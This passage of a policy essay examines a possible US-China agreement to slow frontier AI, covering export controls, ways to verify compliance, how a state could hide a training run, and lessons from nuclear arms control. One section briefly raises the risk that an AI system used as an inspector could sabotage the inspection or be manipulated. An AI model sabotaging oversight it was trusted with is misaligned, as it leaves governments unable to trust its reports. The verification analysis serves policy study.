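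The objection is that the controls make the talks less likely to succeed. Both claims can be right, because chip controls affect China's choice in more than one way. In the assurance game described earlier, each country gets 4 if both pace, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it paces alone. China will therefore pace if it thinks the United States is at least two-thirds likely to do so. Suppose export controls take half a point off both of China's payoffs from racing. The controls would then help by lowering that threshold from two-thirds to one-half.

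But controls that stay in place during a joint slowdown also make the slowdown worse for China. If they also reduce its payoff for pacing together from 4 to 3, China needs to be 75% confident that the United States will keep its word, which is more than it needed without controls. The controls may also lower that confidence. Judging by these numbers, which are only illustrative, export controls would help most if Washington promised to relax them in return for China's compliance. Amodei's plan does not include such a promise.

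Events in November 2026 support both sides of this dispute. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport and called for coordination on AI safety, so the controls did not stop the two from talking. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) nonetheless counted the new curbs among the threats to better relations. Talking about safety also requires very little of China, and Xi would find it much harder to limit Chinese companies in the same week that Washington cut off more of their chips.

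Relaxing the controls may be worth less to Beijing than it used to be. The H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while the country tried to develop its own chips. If that continues, Washington will have less to offer each year in exchange for a slowdown.

Offering China chips would also be risky for the United States, because it could not take them back if China left the agreement. Renting out compute would be safer. A data centre in Malaysia could serve Chinese companies as long as China kept to its limits, and its operator could cut them off if China broke them. The November rule made such access harder to get, but the United States could reverse that by granting licences.

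## Whether compliance could be checked

The United States could cut off China's access to rented compute for breaking an agreement only if it could tell that China had broken it. China would need to know just as much about American companies, and it would be unlikely to rely on the White House's assurances.

### What inspectors would need to see

Chips are the easiest thing to observe because they are physical, expensive, and made in a few factories. A large training run is harder to observe. It uses thousands of chips and many megawatts of electricity, but so does running finished models for customers, and the two look much the same from outside the building.

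AI use inside research is even harder to check. A model that helps design its successor runs on the same chips as one that answers customers' questions. Only the content differs, and Amodei's speed limit depends on someone seeing that content. A better algorithm may leave no physical trace, because it can be a few lines of code or an idea that a researcher takes to another job.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the hardware problem into three tasks: finding the chips that already exist, tracking new ones from the factory, and making sure nobody misuses monitored chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because it gets much harder as sites get smaller. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods by how close they are to use and concludes that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. The table covers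 the main methods, including two that depend more on people than on hardware.

| Method | Readiness | Secrets it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and factory accounting | Needs engineering but no new science | Who owns how many chips | Misses chips that changed hands before it began |
| Satellites and power records | Ready for large sites | Very few | Misses sites below about 10 megawatts |
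| On-site inspection | Ready | Layout and contents of sites, perhaps military ones | Needs many inspectors and the host's consent |
| Location checks on chips | Needs engineering but no new science | Where each chip is | Needs the owner's cooperation |
| Workload meters on chips | Five and a half to eight years away | How much computing a chip does, and what kind | A government with physical access might tamper with them |
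| Re-running parts of a training run | Needs research | Training code, data and model weights | Covers only the runs a company declares |
| Embedded evaluators | Ready | Almost everything a company does | Cover only the companies that admit them |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Ready | Whatever the source knows | Unpredictable, and hard to use as public proof |

### Counting chips

A registry would give every AI chip an identity and record each step from the factory to the data centre, including resales. This is feasible for new chips because few companies make them or their parts. Inspectors could, for example, compare deliveries of high-bandwidth memory with the number of chips TSMC reports.

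The existing stock of chips is a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use a world total equivalent to 20.2 million H100s. Public evidence links 15.7 million of these to specific companies. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Further work could trace many of those, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might still be unaccounted for.

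Export controls have already tested chip accounting. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's records of the company's sites covered about 86,000. The discrepancy was enough to raise concern, but it did not show where the other roughly 50,000 chips were. To estimate total smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had noticed about a quarter of the diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. A new chip registry would start with the same uncertainty about how many chips had been diverted.

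The U.S. government could improve its records on AI chips fairly quickly. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks on where chips are, who uses them and what for. They think these checks could be in place in about a year, and they would leave much of the work to private companies because the Commerce Department's export control bureau has limited resources.

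### Looking for data centres

Analysts can identify a large data centre in satellite images by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, an image-classification program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

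Small data centres can be hard to identify from the outside. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records may not identify a data centre either, because paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power at a steady rate day and night.

Satellites can observe data centres without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using them alongside other methods as an independent check on what companies publish. Satellite images can show that a data centre exists and is growing, but not what it computes.

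### Inside a data centre

Inspectors who can enter a site can count the chips, install cameras and power meters, and confirm that machines are switched off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) emphasises that such access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, relies heavily on verification. It would require anyone with more than 16 H100 chips in one place (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips there, while intelligence agencies and police searched for chips hidden elsewhere. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

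At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years for a banned run of 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days for 10²², the level at which the draft starts to require approval. The cluster limit would therefore prevent banned runs at unmonitored sites, but not the smaller runs that need approval. The limit would also be less effective if developers learned to train across many small sites. A hundred clusters of 16 chips could finish the banned run in 18 days if linking them over the internet did not slow them down. In practice it would slow them somewhat, but Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

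Some checks could run on the chips themselves. To verify a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

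Measuring what a chip computes is much further off. The H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could alter them through the chip's built-in software. A meter that a hostile government could not secretly alter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip companies started now, such meters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. METR forecasts that AI will be doing nearly all AI research by then.

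*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests recording the traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world, without involving the chips. This should suit an agreement between rivals, because neither has to trust the other's processors. But inspectors would still have to work out whether the recording matched the work the company had declared and whether the agreement allowed that work.

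### Re-running a training run

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights as it processes data. A company could save the weights at regular intervals and record the data it used in between. An inspector would then pick an interval at random, repeat the training from the saved weights with the same data, and check whether the result matched the next saved set.

An inspector could check a training run by repeating a random sample of its intervals. If a company had falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 50 at random would expose it about 92% of the time. The hard part is keeping the model and its data secret, since whoever repeats the work needs both. One proposal is to repeat the work on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, but researchers have not yet worked out a secure and efficient procedure. A company could also record one run accurately and secretly carry out another elsewhere.

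### Evaluators, whistleblowers and spies

People inside a company can observe things a chip meter could not, such as whether researchers have started using a new model before its waiting period ends. The U.S. nuclear regulator has similarly kept full-time inspectors at every U.S. nuclear power plant since 1978. Karpf worries that evaluators will grow too close to the companies that host them. This would matter less if some evaluators worked for a rival government, but a company would then risk far more by letting them in.

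IFP describes a possible way around this: a trusted AI system would read the confidential material, report only whether the company broke the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Both governments would need confidence in the system. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that an AI reviewer must be good at the job, resist manipulation and have no intention of sabotaging the inspection. After the attack on Hugging Face, negotiators may find it hard to accept without evidence that a system meets these conditions.

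Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. On rewarding whistleblowers, he cites the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He would also consider asylum for an informant's family. But a Chinese engineer who reported a state project would take a much greater risk than an American who leaked a company's plans, so Beijing would probably learn more from whistleblowers than Washington would. And a government that discovers a violation through a spy may be unable to prove it publicly without exposing the spy.

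### A hidden training run

How much of this a cheat could evade depends on the size of the run. An H100 working at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run's duration in seconds is its total operations divided by the product of 4 × 10¹⁴ and the number of chips. The table's limits of 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations come from other draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare with MIRI's.

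| Size of run | Chips | Duration | Share of China's stock | Share of U.S. stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's limit) | 1,000 | 29 days | 0.04% to 0.09% | less than 0.01% |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 29 days | 0.4% to 0.9% | 0.07% |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 29 days | 4% to 9% | 0.7% |
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 9½ months | 4% to 9% | 0.7% |

The higher percentages for China assume the 1.12 million H100s in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, which leaves out smuggled chips. The lower ones assume 2.8 million, the central estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which gives a range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That range is 30 times the size of the largest project in the table, so nobody could detect the project from a gap in the national total. The American figures assume that the United States has 72% of the world's stock. All the shares are probably smaller now, since Epoch AI estimates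 that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025.

A run at MIRI's limit would therefore be very hard to find. A site with a thousand chips would not stand out in overhead imagery, and a hundred chips in a shipping container could do the same work in nine and a half months. A project with 100,000 chips in one place would draw at least 100 megawatts and should be visible. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if a state actively hides its chips, nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. American cheating would be harder to detect than Chinese cheating, because the United States has a much larger stock of chips in which to hide a project of the same size.

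Inspectors would have chances to detect a secret project before its final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs. A secret project would likewise need months of experiments, as well as staff and electricity. It would also be small by industry standards. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five companies Epoch AI compared, was using about 615,000. A project with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would struggle to win an open race, but if everyone else had stopped, it might need to go only slightly beyond the frontier to take the lead.

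Inspectors could also combine weak methods. Suppose satellites, chip accounting and informants each have a 30% chance of exposing a project in time. If the chances are independent, at least one method succeeds about 66% of the time. In the game described earlier, a state would then pace if it thought its rival was at least about 41% likely to comply. The chances are probably not fully independent, because a government that hides its chips from satellites will also choose its staff carefully. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a review that draws on interviews with 18 experts, found little clarity about how to combine methods so that they cover each other's weak points without creating new ones.

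### Better algorithms on permitted chips

A company could declare all its chips, admit every inspector and still make its models more capable by finding better algorithms. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000, roughly the fewest that satellites can reliably detect, in about two years at the low end of the range or about seven months at the high end.

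Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven. An agreement that assumed steady progress could become obsolete before anyone had time to revise it.

The usual reply is to restrict research as well as chips, and this might work. Scher notes that many ideas succeed in small experiments but fail at scale, so researchers who want to push the frontier need larger clusters, which are easier to find. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Scher guesses that if governments made the research a crime, research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, even the 10% figure would stretch the two years above to about 21. Progress would probably slow less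 than that, because the people who continued might be the most capable or have government support.

Scher lists 28 ways to enforce such a ban, from interviews with researchers to sting operations. One of the more promising is to review the code of every training run on monitored chips. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster, but it would want a large one to make full use of the algorithm. If most large clusters were monitored, inspectors could ask where the unfamiliar method came from. The team could avoid the question only if it also had enough hidden chips for the large run.

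Small experiments would still escape detection. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier catalogue took less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could find all clusters that small. Scher also warns that governments could use the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A system for tracking thousands of scientists and reading their work would make such abuse tempting.

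Automated research would undermine the reply further, because a secret project could then copy its researchers instead of recruiting them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips in a single cluster can run the finished model. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so no government could prove that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would have to monitor how people used AI as well as how they trained it. Companies already screen their models' conversations for dangerous requests and could screen for AI research too, but proving to a foreign government that they were screening everything would be much harder.

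An agreement would therefore be easiest to check before AI can do most AI research, and the July signatories think AI may soon be able to. Verification also looks better suited to a short slowdown of large training runs than to a decades-long ban on research. In Gan's main example, the pause of almost 19 months could last about 25 months if each country could verify that the other was doing a matching amount of safety research. That is still far shorter than MIRI's decades-long ban.

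### What the United States could build alone

Read literally, the July statement calls for tools, and Washington could start on most of them without Beijing's agreement. IFP reports that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI, even on an optimistic count. It wants the Commerce Department's testing centre and the industry to lead a consortium that would set goals, award grants and share equipment. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. The U.S. government or an AI company could easily afford this, though it would be a lot for a university.

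IFP's most useful idea may be a contest in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements and catch each other cheating. Each team would get a small cluster of less than one megawatt and make agreements with the others about how to use it. The organisers would pay prizes to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught, and to teams that proved another team had broken one. Negotiators now mostly guess at the chances of detection, and the results would give them some measurements. IFP also recommends a full-scale data centre built for verification, research programmes at DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation, and more intelligence work on foreign compute.

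The United States could register most of the world's AI chips alone, since American companies own them. Congress could require those companies to report their large training runs and admit evaluators. This would test these methods of checking compliance on the world's largest data centres and give Beijing something to inspect, though it would not show what China was doing.

### What needs Chinese cooperation

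Only China can declare its own chips, open its data centres and let foreigners interview its researchers. It would also have to help develop the monitoring technology, because an American meter inside an Nvidia chip can't monitor a Huawei chip, and Chinese officials would suspect any American device of spying. Ansari describes proposals to make the security processor's design open-source so that anyone could examine how it works. Chinese engineers would probably still want to take the device apart and build some of their own.

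The United States would also have to give Chinese inspectors, or people Beijing trusted, access to its data centres, possibly including military ones. Congress might find that harder to accept than the slowdown itself. IFP thinks that with today's technology a reliable agreement would probably require large-scale inspections or the shutdown of data centres, and that without better tools pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing".

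The two governments could start much smaller. IFP suggests using their AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. Each government could, for example, let the other's engineers record the network traffic entering and leaving one ordinary commercial data centre. They would give away few secrets and would learn whether American and Chinese engineers could agree on what the recordings meant.

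## What nuclear arms control shows about U.S. support

American and Soviet officials argued about inspections for most of the Cold War but still reached agreements that restrained both countries. Since 1946, the United States has sponsored or joined many efforts to limit nuclear weapons, and most of them needed the consent of a rival that distrusted it. This record is therefore a test of all four premises.

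| Effort | American position | Main rival's answer | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Monopoly | Refused | International ownership and inspection | Never started |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Ahead | Stopped testing too | Each side's own instruments | Soviet Union resumed in 1961 |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Ahead | Joined | Each side's own instruments | Still in force |
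| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Ahead | Helped to write it | Inspectors in states without nuclear weapons | Still in force |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Near parity | Joined | Satellites | United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Near parity | Joined | Inspectors and satellites | United States left in 2019 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Ahead | Signed | Worldwide network of sensors | Not in force, but widely observed |
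| New START, 2010 | Near parity | Joined | Inspectors and satellites | Expired in February 2026 |

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The offer grew out of a State Department report by consultants who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants thought inspections would not be enough. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes their alternative, a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be helpless if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

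Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a harsher version on 14 June. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no member of the Security Council could veto. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything important. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, while keeping the veto. Only the United States had atomic weapons, so each government was asking the other to take the dangerous step first.

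The commission approved its report, including Baruch's ban on vetoes, on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper article from the next day in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But American sponsorship had not won over the Soviet Union, whose restraint mattered most and which could still block the plan in the Security Council.

Papers from Stalin's files help explain why. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject all verification. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then asked Stalin to let him propose international inspection, and Stalin agreed on 9 November. Stalin could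 accept inspection in a speech without intending to accept an agreement. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have stopped building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

The American government gave him little reason to think otherwise. Its uranium plants in Tennessee were running "full tilt" during the talks, according to a history by one of them, Y-12. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost hope of international control and was negotiating for propaganda. Time magazine called the American plan sound but complained that Baruch seemed to treat the slightest suggested change as an outrage.

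Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", so a more generous offer might have failed too, and the case cannot show what sincere American support would have achieved. But it shows how a country that is behind may respond when it expects to catch up and has to reveal its secrets first. In 1944 two of Roosevelt's science advisers estimated that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A pacing proposal that required China to declare its chips while American companies kept training would repeat Baruch's mistake. The two governments could avoid it by declaring their chips on the same day.

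### Stopping tests without a treaty

In March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began on 31 October. The Soviet Union tested two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not test again for almost three years, although they had signed no agreement and admitted no inspectors. France, which had not promised to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

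Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ended the moratorium at the end of August 1961. His scientists began testing the next day and exploded more than 50 bombs in a little over two months, including the largest ever. They must have been preparing during the moratorium. The United States responded with an underground test within two weeks but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. An AI company could prepare for the end of a pause more easily, by keeping its chips installed and its next training run ready to start, and the other side might get no warning.

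Meanwhile the negotiators failed to agree on a permanent ban on all tests, mainly because monitors could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. American physicists had also calculated in 1959 that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Khrushchev was willing to accept two or three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted at least seven.

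### Kennedy's offer and the treaty of 1963

President Kennedy tried a smaller step. On 10 June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and that talks would soon begin in Moscow. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty there on 25 July, after less than two weeks of talks. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

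Khrushchev had rejected a similar treaty the year before, so Kennedy's promise may well have helped. But between the rejection and the promise, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders. The promise also gave up little, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in November 1962 and could keep testing underground. The United States could test China in a similar way by imposing a short wait between AI models and repeating it only if China imposed one too.

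A rival can also ignore such an offer. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan kept testing, and Gorbachev resumed Soviet tests after about 18 months.

Kennedy's treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which governments could detect from outside the tester's territory. It allowed most underground tests and so needed no inspectors. Hall (2026) notes in *30 years later* that the nuclear powers went on developing new weapons through underground tests. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

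The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. An AI agreement limited to what satellites can see might have a similar weakness, because researchers could continue with smaller clusters and better algorithms. Such an agreement would be worthwhile only if dangerous progress depended on the largest sites.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In August 1967 they submitted identical draft treaties in Geneva, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. They filled it in the following January, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. To reach agreement, the United States had dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet that West Germany would have helped run, which mattered more to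 the Soviet Union than any general American statement against proliferation.

The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they get access to civil nuclear technology, and all members promise to pursue disarmament talks. American allies had a further reason to join because the United States had promised to defend them. In the 1970s Washington also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon work that might have led to a bomb.

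Some allies still took years to ratify the treaty. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, and West Germany did not ratify it until 1975. Governments would have more to fear from inspections of AI data centres, because an inspector might see the work of banks, hospitals, intelligence agencies and rival companies in the same building. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's army or its other industries.

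About 190 countries eventually joined the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. France and China joined only in 1992, so the treaty worked for more than two decades without two of the five recognised nuclear powers.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the strongest case in nuclear arms control of U.S. support bringing countries into an agreement and helping to keep them there. However, most of those countries had no nuclear weapons to give up, and the two superpowers kept theirs. The treaty is therefore a better model for extending a U.S.-China pacing agreement to other countries than for reaching one. Access to advanced chips could then serve as the incentive to join, as access to civil nuclear technology did under the treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz,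 2025) cites the argument that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw restraint as a shared interest. The United States and China have not yet reached a similar understanding about AI.

### Limits between near equals

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles and bombers. The United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union refused. Eight years later the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missile launchers than the United States, and it accepted a freeze. The United States had sponsored both proposals, but the second did not lock the Soviet Union into a large disadvantage.

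President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze missile launchers for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two small missile defence sites. Kosygin, the Soviet premier, had rejected limits on defences in 1967, but both sides came to see that large defences on one side would encourage the other to build more missiles. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. Congress approved the Interim Agreement by ordinary legislation, which also looks like the most practical route for AI.

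Both governments could accept the limits because satellites let them count missile silos without sending anyone into the other country. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what they were meant to monitor. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and SALT I did not limit that number. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. Better algorithms could undermine a limit on chips in a similar way.

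In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI accepts that the SALT treaties did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals, but treats them as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate and argues that they prepared the way for deeper cuts. This argument is fair, since both governments said they would keep observing the Interim Agreement when it expired in October 1977, while they negotiated a successor. A short agreement can therefore outlast its deadline, as long as neither side sees a large gain in leaving.

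China's best AI models are close behind those of the United States, but the United States has far more compute, so it is hard to say whether the two are near equals. The Soviet Union accepted SALT I although the United States was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile, and the United States accepted that the Soviets would have more launchers. China might likewise accept having fewer chips if it were confident in its algorithms and electricity supply. If it sees its lack of chips as a sign of permanent inferiority, the precedent of 1964 is more relevant.

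### The test ban that never took effect

President Clinton was the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, on 24 September 1996. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, leaving it 19 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. Eight have never done so, including the United States and China, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

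Countries have nevertheless almost stopped testing. Since Clinton signed, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly exploded nuclear devices, and none of them had signed the treaty. North Korea's last test was in 2017. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), director Daryl Kimball counted 188 signatures in October 2026 and no open violations.

An American law helped start this restraint. In 1992 Congress suspended nuclear tests for nine months and banned them after September 1996 unless another country tested. Congress would probably want a very similar escape clause in a law on pacing AI development. India met the 1992 law's condition in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks, but the United States did not resume testing.

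The United States had little reason to resume full nuclear testing. It had already carried out more than 1,000 tests and could study its weapons with computers and laboratory experiments. Experts quoted in Losey (2025) warned that a return to full American tests would lead other countries to test too and let them catch up. This resembles an assurance game. Restraint lasted despite the Senate's vote because it suited the United States. A leading AI developer has no comparable reason to stop, since its next model may be worth far more than its last one.

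China's signature is more encouraging, because China had carried out only 45 tests and by signing accepted a permanent disadvantage in experience. But China and France insisted on final tests before they stopped, and China held its last one in July 1996, less than two months before the UN adopted the treaty. Negotiators of an AI agreement should likewise expect companies to rush through one last large training run.

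The treaty's members began building ways to check compliance without waiting for it to enter into force. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for the treaty, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that the treaty's monitoring system would have 337 stations and laboratories when complete. Many already collect data on earthquakes, sound waves and other signs of an explosion. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were practising inspections in Namibia. This is a good precedent for the request in the July statement, because governments built and shared the tools without a binding ban.

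However, the organisation cannot carry out real on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force, so it may be unable to settle an accusation about a very small test. In early 2026 the United States accused China of conducting one in June 2020. Kimball called the available data inconclusive. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia and China denied American accusations of testing.

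President Trump had already called for American tests "on an equal basis" in autumn 2025. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. The United States had not exploded a nuclear device by early October 2026. On 30 September the NNSA, which maintains American nuclear weapons, set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of muffled tests (NNSA, 2026). Physicists had worried about such tests in 1959, and the problem remained. If governments can still disagree about an explosion after more than 60 years of research, they are likely to disagree about whether a data centre was training a forbidden model.

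### The American exits and the end of New START

The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it was leaving the ABM Treaty, because President George W. Bush wanted to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited. The exit took effect six months later, and the next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty on multiple warheads that had never entered into force. Cooperation did not end at once, since the two countries had signed a less detailed treaty on cutting their arsenals weeks before the exit took effect.

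The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further than SALT I by banning an entire class of land-based missiles. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 while inspectors watched. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new missile, which Russia denied. Trump withdrew the United States from the treaty in August 2019. His administration also objected that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. A pacing agreement that covered only some of the leading AI developers would give future presidents the same argument for leaving.

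New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. Kommersant reported that Washington was not interested because it wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That would be a very weak replacement for a treaty with numerical limits and inspections.

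China has little reason to join the nuclear arms agreement Trump wants. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). U.S. support for limits is not enough to bring China in when China expects those limits to preserve a large American lead.

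The exits confirm that a later president can abandon even a treaty that the Senate approved by a huge majority. But the ABM Treaty was in force for almost 30 years, the INF Treaty for 31 and New START for 15. The United States supported the Iran deal, which was only a political commitment, for less than three. When both sides wanted them to, American promises have lasted longer than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain for safety research, and longer than the ten years by which Plan A would delay superintelligence.

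### How far the comparison with AI goes

Nuclear weapons differ from AI in ways that affect how much of this record could apply to pacing. The table draws partly on a list by Zaidi and Dafoe.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Consequence for an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main value | Military | Commercial as well as military | Restraint costs more |
| Developers | A few governments | A few leading companies and many followers | Governments must also control private firms |
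| What inspectors can count | Missiles, launchers and bomb material | Chips | Algorithms escape the count |
| Copying | Each bomb needs scarce material | Anyone with the weights can copy a model | Theft matters much more |
| Evidence of danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Smaller incidents and disputed forecasts | Governments may disagree about the risk |
| Gain from having more | Levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack | No known limit | Parity may not satisfy anyone |

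The commercial difference is probably the hardest to overcome. A government that gives up a missile loses a weapon that only it would have bought, but a limit on frontier AI also affects investors, workers and customers who may have no interest in national security. Companies may move their research or pay for political campaigns against the limit.

Copying also weakens the comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A spy who steals a bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to make, while a stolen model's weights need only a few chips to run. An agreement therefore could not recall models that had already spread.

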